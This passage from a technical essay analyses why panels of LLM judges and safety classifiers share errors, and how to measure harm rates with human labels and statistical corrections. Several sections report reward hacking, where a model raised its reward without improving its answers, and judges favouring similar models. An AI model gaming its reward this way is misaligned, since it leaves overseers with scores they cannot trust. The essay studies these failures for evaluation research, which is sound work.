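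Comparing the models with people gives a better idea of how much ambiguity matters. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and calculated their effective number, which was 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The draws were independent, so these numbers fall below ten only because some items are harder or more ambiguous than others. Solving the formula for correlation gives 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 for the human labels, against 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the language models. Ambiguity as people experience it would then account for about a fifth of the models' correlation on MNLI and half of it on AlphaNLI. The rest could come from shared training, or from items that are hard for language models but not for people. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the panel fails in the same way under both.

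The other objection is that language inference is not a safety task. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) partly answers this by testing 32 newer models on 1,000 comments from Civil Comments, each labelled for toxicity by at least 50 people. By the same formula, the 32 judges were worth 1.68 independent ones, fewer than on any of the three language-inference datasets (1.97 to 2.23). An effective number of 1.68 implies a mean correlation of about 0.58.

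That figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary moderation. Li and colleagues took equal numbers of comments from five levels of toxicity, so borderline comments were far more common than usual. Part of the overlap may also arise because the judges and annotators define toxicity differently. If all 32 judges have a lower threshold for calling a comment toxic than the annotators did, they will all be marked wrong on the same borderline comments, and adding more judges with that threshold would not change the outcome.

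Li and colleagues also used the share of judges who called a comment toxic to estimate the share of people who did. The 32 judges' estimate was about as accurate as one from 1.5 randomly chosen annotators would be, so a developer who wanted to know how divided people are about a comment would learn more by asking two people.

### Panels that beat their members

Earlier results were more encouraging. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) combined three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) as a cheaper substitute for GPT-4. The judges compared answers to factual questions with reference answers, and the team used Cohen's kappa to measure the judges' agreement with human graders.

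| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Kohli reconciles the two studies by describing this one as a comparison with the average judge. The panel did beat the average, but it also beat every member on two of the three question sets and ranked chatbots more accurately than any member. Its lead over the best member on those two sets was small, at 0.014 and 0.004. GPT-4 did poorly on Natural Questions partly because of its prompt. An instruction not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

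The panel's clearest advantage was fairness between the models it graded. On one set of questions, each judge whose own answers were graded overrated them more than any other judge did. There is no reason to expect Haiku to share GPT-3.5's bias toward its own answers, so a vote can cancel that bias. On another set, the gap between judged and human-graded accuracy had a standard deviation across models of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

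A panel can help even when it is equivalent to only a few independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 judge configurations with a mean error correlation of 0.36. Together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel was still more accurate than any single configuration. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

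Whether a panel beats its best member depends largely on how unequal the members are. Two effective judges are better than one if all the members are about equally good, but if one is much better than the rest, the others' votes can make the panel less accurate than that judge alone. In Kohli's panel, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges also raised it. A developer needs labelled texts to identify the best judge. Without them, a panel at least protects against picking a bad one.

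### More capable models share more mistakes

The correlation between judges seems to be rising as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, whose questions have three wrong options each, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models that shared a developer or architecture overlapped more. More accurate models also overlapped more, even after accounting for those ties. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

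The study then used some of these models as judges, treating the judge's own answers as the answer key. The distortion this causes is easy to write down:

$$\text{judged}-\text{true accuracy}=P(\text{both wrong, same answer})-P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

Suppose a hypothetical judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model is right on 60%. On 5% of all questions the model is right and the judge is wrong, and on another 15% both are wrong. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the model gains 9 points for wrong answers and loses 5 for right ones, so the judge scores it at 64%. If the model comes from the judge's own family and they share 90% of those wrong answers, the score is 68.5%. The judge underrates a model better than itself, because it marks the model down wherever the model is right and the judge is wrong. The real judges also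 overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own family, and underrated stronger ones.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar bias in judges that read free-text answers. Similarity was measured with an index that is 0 when two models agree as often as their accuracies would predict and 1 when they agree completely. The index counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Nine judges graded 39 models, and every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The relationship remained after controlling for accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%).

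Excluding a model from judging itself doesn't remove the bias. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The team acknowledges that its results are correlations and don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

The two panel studies fit the trend. Li and colleagues tested newer models than Kohli did, and their effective numbers imply mean correlations of 0.49 on MNLI, 0.43 on SNLI and 0.48 on AlphaNLI, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 in Kohli's panel. The comparison is confounded because the newer panel includes up to five models from one company.

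Judges built in different ways can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with Jev and with Perplexity's Decider, an open model of the same type. Jev and the Decider return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, while LLM judges can reason before they answer. The texts were mostly essays and chatbot replies that people had rated for quality. On the 84 wrong ratings about which Jev was most confident, 96.0% of the 252 verdicts from three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

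Many of those ratings were debatable, since the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 Jev errors that had several human raters. But the overlap still limits what a second judge can add. No typical jury drawn from these judges was significantly more accurate than its best member. The team also tried keeping the decision model's confident verdicts and sending the rest to an LLM judge. This saved money, but with the cheaper LLM judges it gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. In the human audit of Jev's training runs, stronger judges also missed almost all the harmful answers that Jev confidently passed.

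### Shared and private error

Afrin and Shihab show why a panel can't discover this problem by examining its own votes. In the simplest version of their argument, judge $j$ gives an answer the score

$$r_j=q+c+u_j$$

Here $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges share, and $u_j$ is judge $j$'s private error. The errors average zero over the possible answers and are independent of one another, and the private errors all have the same variance. Averaging $J$ judges leaves $q$ and $c$ untouched and shrinks only the private part, so the variance of the panel's error is

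$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}$$

In this model, the correlation between judges equals the fraction of one judge's error variance that is shared. With Kohli's figure of 0.391, averaging nine judges cuts the variance from 1 to 0.391 + 0.609/9 = 0.459, a factor of 2.18. About 85% of the remaining variance is shared error, and adding more judges can reduce only the other 15%.

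Next, consider disagreement, measured as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. Subtracting the mean removes both $q$ and $c$, since every score contains them equally:

$$r_j-\bar r=u_j-\bar u,\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

Disagreement therefore measures only private error, the part that averaging already reduces. If one panel of nine has error that is 90% shared and another has error that is 10% shared, the judges on the second panel disagree nine times as much, yet the variance of their average error is less than a quarter as large. A developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would get the less reliable average.

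Many teams send a text to human reviewers when their judges disagree. Shared errors never trigger that review because the judges agree. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments on true and false statements, a second model disagreed on only about two fifths of the false statements that the more accurate model had accepted.

The last step is the identification limit. Take any quantity $h$ that averages zero over the possible answers, add it to the true quality and subtract it from the shared error:

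$$(q+h)+(c-h)+u_j=q+c+u_j=r_j$$

Suppose nine judges all rate an answer about 0.9 for safety. The answer may deserve 0.9, with no shared error, or 0.2, with a shared error of 0.7. The scores are the same in both cases, so no average, correlation or weighting calculated from them can tell the cases apart. Adding judges with the same error would only add scores near 0.9. Kohli could measure the correlations because people had labelled the items. Afrin and Shihab conclude that a developer needs either an outside measure of quality or an extra assumption about the errors, and they propose a method that uses two outside measures.

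Logic can supply an assumption of that kind. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models about opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if we don't know which claim is right. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the minimum covered 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset.

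The check misses consistent errors. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. For example, a safety team could ask its judges whether a text is harmful and, separately, whether it is harmless. If the text contained a coded insult that the judges had never learned, they would call it harmless both times, and the check would not flag the error.

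Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activations to pick out shared errors among the claims that both models accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kind of data it had learned from, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. The activations therefore carry some information that the verdicts lack, but training the detector required labelled examples.

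### Panels as rewards

Shared errors matter more when a panel supplies the reward, because training searches for answers that score well. The earlier limit on how far choosing the best of $K$ answers can overstate quality, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$, becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{k_{\text{eff}}}}$$

for a panel under the same assumptions. With an effective number of 2.18, nine judges choosing among 20 answers have about the same limit as one judge choosing among 4. The panel buys some room for optimisation, and a longer search uses it up.

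Ensembles, or groups of reward models, have also shown real but limited benefits. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that an ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. Two cautious rules worked best, one using the lowest score from any member and the other subtracting a penalty from the average when members disagree. Choosing the best of many answers showed no overoptimization with either rule, whereas a plain average allowed it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, even the cautious rules needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent overoptimization.

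Both rules rely on disagreement, so they can stop an answer that fools one member but not one that fools them all. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles worked better when the members were pretrained from different random seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. Both kinds beat a single model, but some reward hacking (raising the score without improving the answer) persisted in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors.

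Two more recent papers reach the same conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors average out to zero, a model trained on $n$ of them approaches the best achievable result at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the members share a bias, training still converges, but to a model optimized for their biased average. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics and rewarded it with the average verdict of four models from different developers, including the model being trained. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator. Accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising.

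Afrin and Shihab measured the benefit on mathematics problems with known answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and panels of up to five judges chose among them. A panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overstated the quality of its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores, including the two cautious rules, led to significantly better choices than the plain average. The small model solved only about 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, so the experiment had little power to detect differences.

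### Choosing members and a voting rule

A safety panel's errors also depend on its voting rule. A majority vote passes a harmful text if most judges miss it. A stricter rule passes a text only if every judge does, so it lets through only the harmful texts that all of them miss. With Jev and Llama Guard 3 as the judges, this rule would have only halved Jev's confident misses, because Llama Guard 3 also missed the other half. The stricter rule also raises more false alarms, because one mistaken judge is enough to flag a harmless text.

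Developers can also choose judges for their differences. Li and colleagues examined every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 judges on all four datasets. The five or seven most accurate judges never made the best panel. Replacing one or two of them raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a related measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, but their verdicts repeated those of others on the panel. Their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

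Choosing panels this way requires labelled texts. Li and colleagues also chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones. The gains were also modest for toxicity. The five most accurate judges matched the human majority on 68.5% of comments, and the best replacements raised that to 69.9%.

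## Ways to measure without the classifier that shaped the model

A developer without labelled texts can still score the model with a different classifier from the one that shaped it. This takes little effort, but it catches only the errors that the two classifiers don't share. With a few hundred human labels, the developer can correct much of the remaining error. For some kinds of harm, a check that uses no classifier works better than either method.

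### Keeping one judge out of training

In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to recover after starting to reason towards a harmful answer. One version of Qwen3Guard labelled the finished answers to determine the reward. Another checked the reasoning token by token to find where it turned unsafe, and the model then practised continuing safely from that point. For the published scores, the team used Llama Guard 3 to measure safety and GPT-4o to measure refusals, instead of Qwen3Guard.

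One trained 7-billion-parameter model safely answered 91.3% of a set of disguised harmful requests, up from 48.1% before training. Reinforcement learning without the recovery practice reached 70.5%. Llama Guard 3 scored the answers, so errors that only Qwen3Guard makes can't explain these results, but errors that both classifiers make could. A full evaluation took about 5 hours of GPU time, compared with 150 for a training run, so the compute required is no reason to skip scoring with a second classifier.

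The separation is incomplete, however, because Qwen3Guard produced the safety scores that the team plots over the course of training for two of the models. The team uses these plots to support its claim that the method learns faster than ordinary reinforcement learning.

The team also compared the token-level guard with GPT-4o on 2,935 pieces of unfinished reasoning. GPT-4o labeled almost nine in ten of the pieces unsafe, so it would have agreed with most flags even if they had been random. Its agreement with 94.2% of the guard's flags is therefore weak evidence for the team's conclusion that the guard rarely raises false alarms. The published counts imply that the guard flagged about 30% of the pieces GPT-4o labeled safe and missed about 35% of those it labeled unsafe.

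### Crossing two evaluators

A developer with two judges can train a model on one judge's scores and evaluate it with the other. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) applies this method to agents, which are models that act through software tools. Plaut had 27 language models attempt the 144 tasks of the ToolEmu benchmark, such as changing a patient's medication or freeing up disk space. Two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut then trained some models on Qwen's scores and evaluated them with GPT-5 mini, and did the reverse for others.

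Learning only the quirks of one judge would not raise a model's score from the other. Plaut's main result, that 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness, is therefore unlikely to depend on such quirks. But both judges used the same instructions and the same prepared list of risks for each task, so a risk missing from that list would be missing from the training and from both evaluations.

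Crossing doubles the number of training runs. For little extra cost, it can also measure how much reuse inflates a score. Let $S_{ij}$ be the score that judge $j$ gives to the model trained on judge $i$'s labels. The average inflation is

$$\frac{(S_{11}-S_{12})+(S_{22}-S_{21})}{2}$$

If judge 1 is more lenient than judge 2, its leniency raises both $S_{11}$ and $S_{21}$, so it cancels out. Plaut reports only the crossed scores, $S_{12}$ and $S_{21}$. Each judge could also have scored the models trained on its own labels, which would have supplied the other two scores without any new training. The formula can't detect errors that both judges make, since these raise all four scores.

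### Why a different name is not enough

A judge from another company can still share the training classifier's misses, as Llama Guard 3 shared many of Jev's. It can also fail by measuring something else. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models kept out of their panels, one built on Llama and the other on Mistral. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on answers to school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one model scored highly tended slightly to get lower scores from the other. The mathematics problems had an answer key, which showed that both models were useful there. When at least one candidate answer was correct, they ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time. The open-ended prompts had no comparable check, so a chatbot developer would not know which model's scores to trust.

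### Reading what the classifier passed

Reading the texts that a classifier flags reveals its false alarms. Its misses are among the texts it passed. If other classifiers may share those misses, the only reliable way to find them is to have people read a random sample of the passed texts.

Finding nothing in such a sample is informative too. If a share $p$ of the passed texts is harmful, the chance that $n$ random ones include no harmful text is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

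$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a bound of about 1% for 300 clean texts and 0.1% for 3,000.

The count of zero failures has to come from human reviewers, however. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic quality check passed all 100 test conversations, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, the check catches at most about 13% of such defects.

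The LLM judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the automatic check reported no failures because it never used the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. A second LLM judge connected in the same way would not have changed the result.

### Spending labels where they matter

A simple random sample wastes most of its labels on obviously harmless texts. Stratified sampling divides the texts into groups, or strata, and samples some more heavily than others. The classifier's scores are a convenient way to form the groups, and the estimate stays unbiased even if the scores are poor. Suppose a model has written 10,000 outputs, 220 of them harmful, and the developer can label 500 of the outputs.

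| Group | Outputs | Harmful | Labels | Harmful outputs expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| Passed, score near the threshold | 900 | 90 | 140 | 14 |
| Passed, low score | 9,000 | 50 | 340 | 1.9 |

The sample would contain about 32 harmful outputs, or 6.4%, almost three times the true rate of 2.2%. To correct for the uneven sampling, the developer weights each group's harmful share $\hat p_g$ by the group's share of all outputs, $W_g$:

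$$\hat p=\sum_g W_g\,\hat p_g,\qquad \text{standard error}=\sqrt{\sum_g W_g^2\,\frac{\hat p_g(1-\hat p_g)}{n_g}}$$

The standard error is 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.66 for 500 outputs drawn at random. A random sample would need about 1,120 labels to match it. The estimate is most precise when each group's number of labels is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels, $\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)}$. The developer has to guess that standard deviation in advance, but a bad guess only makes the estimate less precise and doesn't bias it.

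The low-scoring group still gets two thirds of the labels, because it is so large that even a small share of harmful outputs adds up. Each harmful output found there represents 26 others, so it raises the estimate by a quarter of a percentage point.

### Correcting a flagged rate for known errors

If a developer knows how often a classifier errs, it can correct the classifier's total without reading any of the new texts. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Rogan and Gladen published the standard solution in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models. Let $r$ be the share of texts that the classifier flags and, as before, $p$ the share that are harmful, $s$ the classifier's catch rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Flags come from both kinds of text, so

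$$r=s\,p+f\,(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

The filtered corpus in the earlier example has 8,920 documents, 100 of them harmful. The independent classifier flags 266 documents, or 2.98%. It catches 90% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, so the corrected estimate of the harmful share is (2.98 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 1.1%, which matches the true share.

The relative of classifier A flags 140 documents, or 1.57%. On the original corpus it had the same error rates as the independent classifier, but filtering changed them. A has already removed most of the documents that both it and its relative would flag, so the relative catches only 50% of the remaining harmful documents and wrongly flags only 1.02% of the harmless ones.

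| Error rates used for the relative | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| Both from the original corpus (90% and 2%) | −0.5%, reported as 0 |
| False-alarm rate remeasured, catch rate from the original corpus (90% and 1.02%) | 0.6% |
| Both remeasured on the filtered corpus (50% and 1.02%) | 1.1% |

The middle row shows the most likely mistake. A developer can remeasure the false-alarm rate with a few hundred documents from the filtered corpus, since almost all of them are harmless. Remeasuring the catch rate requires many harmful documents from that corpus, which the developer can't find. For A itself, both rates on the filtered corpus are zero, so the formula gives 0/0.

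Small errors in the false-alarm rate also matter a lot when harm is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs, drawn from different reviewers of scientific papers, were similar. The classifier had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) in a test set, so the study reported zero whenever the flagged rate was below 3.2%. With only 94 pairs, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 9%, so a flagged rate of 5% could mean that anywhere from none to 4.5% of the pairs were similar.

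The correction is riskier still for comparing two models, because a judge may err at different rates on each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to judge two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. The difference $s-f$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The formula divides by this difference, so any error in the rates has a larger effect on the corrected score as the judge gets worse.

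The same applies to comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one, or a model before and after safety training. Fiedler recommends estimating $s-f$ separately for each model before trusting a shared correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that also allows error rates to differ between kinds of output.

### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

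Prediction-powered inference avoids imported error rates altogether. The classifier scores every output, people label a random sample of the same outputs, and the developer uses the sample to work out how far off the classifier is. Let $c$ be 1 if the classifier flags an output and $h$ be 1 if people judge it harmful. With $N$ outputs in total and $n$ in the sample,

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-c_j)$$

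Suppose the classifier flags 1.0% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 500, people find 11 harmful outputs and the classifier flags 5. The classifier's count is 6 too low, or 1.2% of the sample, so the estimated rate of harmful outputs is 1.0% + 1.2% = 2.2%.

The human labels alone also give 11/500 = 2.2%. The two estimates agree because the classifier happened to flag 1.0% of the sample too. If it had flagged 8 of the 500, the sample would probably have contained more harmful outputs than usual, and the combined estimate would have been 1.6%.

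The benefit of adding the classifier is a smaller margin of error, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h-c)}{n}$$

Suppose 4 of the 5 flagged outputs are among the 11 harmful ones. The classifier and the people then disagree on 8 outputs, and the standard error is 0.57 percentage points, for a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.3%. Human labels alone give a standard error of 0.66 points and an interval of 0.9% to 3.5%. If none of the 5 flags were correct, the standard error would be 0.80 points, larger than with human labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, prevents this by giving the classifier less weight when its verdicts correlate less with the human labels.

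A circular classifier does no harm with this method. A developer could use A on the corpus that A filtered, where A flags nothing, so both of its terms are zero and the estimate equals the one from human labels alone. However, the human labels have to be on outputs from the model under test, so comparing two models requires two sets of labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points. The true lead was 4.8 points, which fell outside the PPI++ interval.

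### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than PPI++ when people label a random sample and the classifier gives yes-or-no verdicts. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts and the human labels, each label is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without the classifier. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.28, so the limit is 1.4. With 10,000 outputs, the 500 labels are worth about 685.

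Their main theorem is that if a judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. Such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it scores. In a safety evaluation, being right no more often than the model means that the classifier makes at least as many errors as the model writes harmful outputs. Errors are misses plus false alarms, and harmful outputs are misses plus correct flags. The condition therefore holds whenever at least half of the flags are false alarms, which is normal when harm is rare.

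A short calculation shows why. Let $v$ be the share of flags that are correct, and keep $s$, $r$ and $p$ as before. For any classifier that does better than chance,

$$\rho^2=\frac{s-r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{v-p}{1-p}\;\le\;s\,v$$

If at most half of the flags are correct, $v$ and $\rho^2$ are both at most one half. A classifier needs both a high catch rate and few false alarms to save many labels. The independent classifier on the filtered corpus catches 90% of the harmful documents, but only 34% of its flags are correct, so 100 labels with it are worth about 142 without it.

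Raw agreement is a poor guide to these savings. In the example, a classifier that passed everything would agree with the human labels 97.8% of the time but save no labels. When Dorner and colleagues tested judges on a knowledge exam and on chatbot comparisons, the possible savings stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

The theorem leaves some room for larger savings. A judge can beat the limit if checking an answer is much easier than producing a good one. Stratifying the sample can also help, because the theorem assumes that people label a simple random sample. The stratified sample of 500 above was worth 1,120 labels. But when Dorner and colleagues added a judge to an already stratified sample, the judge rarely saved more than half of the labels.

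### Checks with no classifier in them

Answer keys, like those for the exams used to test filtered models, are one check that doesn't use the classifier. Programs can check many other things exactly. For code, a test suite runs the program and compares its output with the correct result. For an agent, a script can check whether the right order reached the database, whether a file that should have stayed is still there, or whether a planted password appears in the agent's messages. These checks take almost no effort to repeat, but someone has to write each one, and they cover only harms the author thought of. A check on the final database also can't show where a conversation went wrong.

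An exact check is also useful only if the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Afrin and Shihab wanted to use a programming benchmark as an exact check, but the small model that wrote the answers passed none of the test suites, so they couldn't use the results to tell better answers from worse ones.

Some evaluations need a language model for part of the scoring. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of LLM judges, uses a small model to check whether a judge's complaint refers to the right passage. For each claim that relies on this model, the study gives a counterpart based on existing labels or an automatic checker, and it recommends giving the counterpart more weight.

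### Using two imperfect anchors

For most kinds of harm no exact check exists, and the best available measures have errors of their own. Afrin and Shihab call an outside measure of quality an anchor. Let a judge's score for an answer be $q+e$, where $q$ is the true quality and $e$ the judge's error, and let an anchor's score be $q+\eta_1$. The developer wants to know the variance of $e$ but can observe only the difference between the two scores. If the errors average zero and are independent,

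$$\operatorname{Var}(e-\eta_1)=\operatorname{Var}(e)+\operatorname{Var}(\eta_1)$$

The anchor's error therefore makes the judge look worse than it is. In a panel, it looks exactly like an error that all the judges share, because the developer compares every judge with the same anchor. A second anchor, with error $\eta_2$, solves the problem. Multiplying the two differences and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e-\eta_1)(e-\eta_2)\big]=\operatorname{Var}(e)-\operatorname{Cov}(e,\eta_1)-\operatorname{Cov}(e,\eta_2)+\operatorname{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2)$$

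If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judge's error, the last three terms are zero and only the quantity the developer wanted remains. In simulations that met this condition, the estimate came within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625.

Real anchors may not meet this condition. Suppose the judge and both anchors share an error with variance $V$. Each covariance then equals $V$, and the result is $\operatorname{Var}(e)-V$. The estimate leaves out the shared error, which is the one the developer most needs to find. Two more language models are therefore poor anchors for a panel of language models. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a held-out judge.

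They also tried to use the method to get a guarantee on real data, with the answer key for school mathematics as one anchor and a Llama-based reward model as the other. The typical estimate of the variance was 0.017, but with 80 pairs of answers the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the guarantee was too loose to be useful. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs. For now, the method is more useful as a warning about relying on a single anchor than as a practical tool.

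### The limits of human labels

All of these corrections treat the human label as correct. The Jev audit's result depended heavily on how the team resolved disagreements between its two annotators, and no formula for sampling error includes that uncertainty. A developer can at least publish the results under different rules for resolving disagreements.

When harm is rare, even careful readers make enough mistakes to distort the result. If 1.1% of the documents in the filtered corpus are harmful and people wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, they will report a rate of 2.1%. A second reading of everything marked harmful removes many of these errors and takes little work, since few texts are marked. In *Catching One in Five*, the first reviewers of one batch of ordering conversations reported 147 suspected problems. A second check, meant to refute each finding, confirmed only 85.

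Labels presented as human may also come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests LLM judges on 54 directories of code. Experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on the experts' scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model.

Raters who work from the classifier's definition of harm, as Welbl and colleagues' raters did, can correct mistakes in how the classifier applies it, but they will miss harms that the definition leaves out. The ordering agent's LLM judge, for example, could score only whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. The reviewers instead recorded whatever went wrong, and half of the 30 recurring problems they found belonged to categories that the judge lacked, including safety. One was how the agent handled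 customers who mentioned an allergy halfway through an order. Part of any human sample should therefore go to raters who have not seen the classifier's categories.

More efficient sampling also makes the annotators' work more unpleasant, because they have to read more harmful text. In the example with 500 labels, a random sample would contain about 11 harmful outputs and the stratified sample about 32.

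### A plan for 3,000 labels

Suppose a developer can pay for 3,000 human labels and has three classifiers with no known connection. Classifier A filters the pretraining data, B supplies the reward, and C scores the finished model. The developer doesn't run C before then, because using it to choose between training runs would help shape the model too.

| Stage | Classifier | What people read | Labels |
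|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | A | 600 random documents that A passed and 100 that it deleted | 700 |
| Reward | B | 250 answers that B passed early in training and 250 from the end | 500 |
| Score | C | 1,500 final outputs, stratified by C's score | 1,500 |
| All | – | Second readings | 300 |

If the readers find nothing harmful among the 600 documents, at most about 0.5% of the filtered corpus is harmful. If A's deletions resemble those in the earlier example, about 17 of the 100 deleted documents will be harmless, which is enough to reveal whether those 17 share a trait, such as a dialect.

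The 500 answers from training can reveal only large failures. They would probably show a rise in missed harm from 1% to 5%, but not one from 1% to 2%, and most of the changes that Lee and colleagues measured in Jev's blind spot were about that small. Detecting those would take thousands of labels, so the developer also has A score the training answers and looks for a growing number that A flags and B passes. The developer can use A for this because A has already shaped the model. People still check some answers because A won't recognise the kinds of harm it missed as a filter.

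The final evaluation gets half of the budget because the published claim depends on it. If the outputs resemble those in the stratified example, the estimate will be 2.2%, give or take 0.5 percentage points. The developer also uses exact checks and answer keys, which need no labels. It can run all three classifiers on the labelled texts to count the misses they share, though few of those texts will be harmful.

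The labels can become circular too. If the developer sees the final result, changes the reward and trains again, the 1,500 labelled outputs have influenced the new model. They also describe only the old model's outputs. Any claim about the new model therefore needs a new sample, and a developer who expects to need a second attempt should keep some of the 3,000 labels for it.

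## Who controls the classifier, and what happens when it changes or closes

The plan for 3,000 labels works only if classifiers A, B and C are still available and unchanged when the developer wants to repeat a measurement. A developer who uses another company's classifier can't guarantee either. Teams that use the same classifier share its errors and also depend on its owner. If the owner retrains it, new scores stop being comparable with old ones, and if the owner closes it, nobody can repeat a published measurement. Perspective's users have already been through retraining, and Perspective closes at the end of 2026.

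### What changed when Jigsaw retrained Perspective

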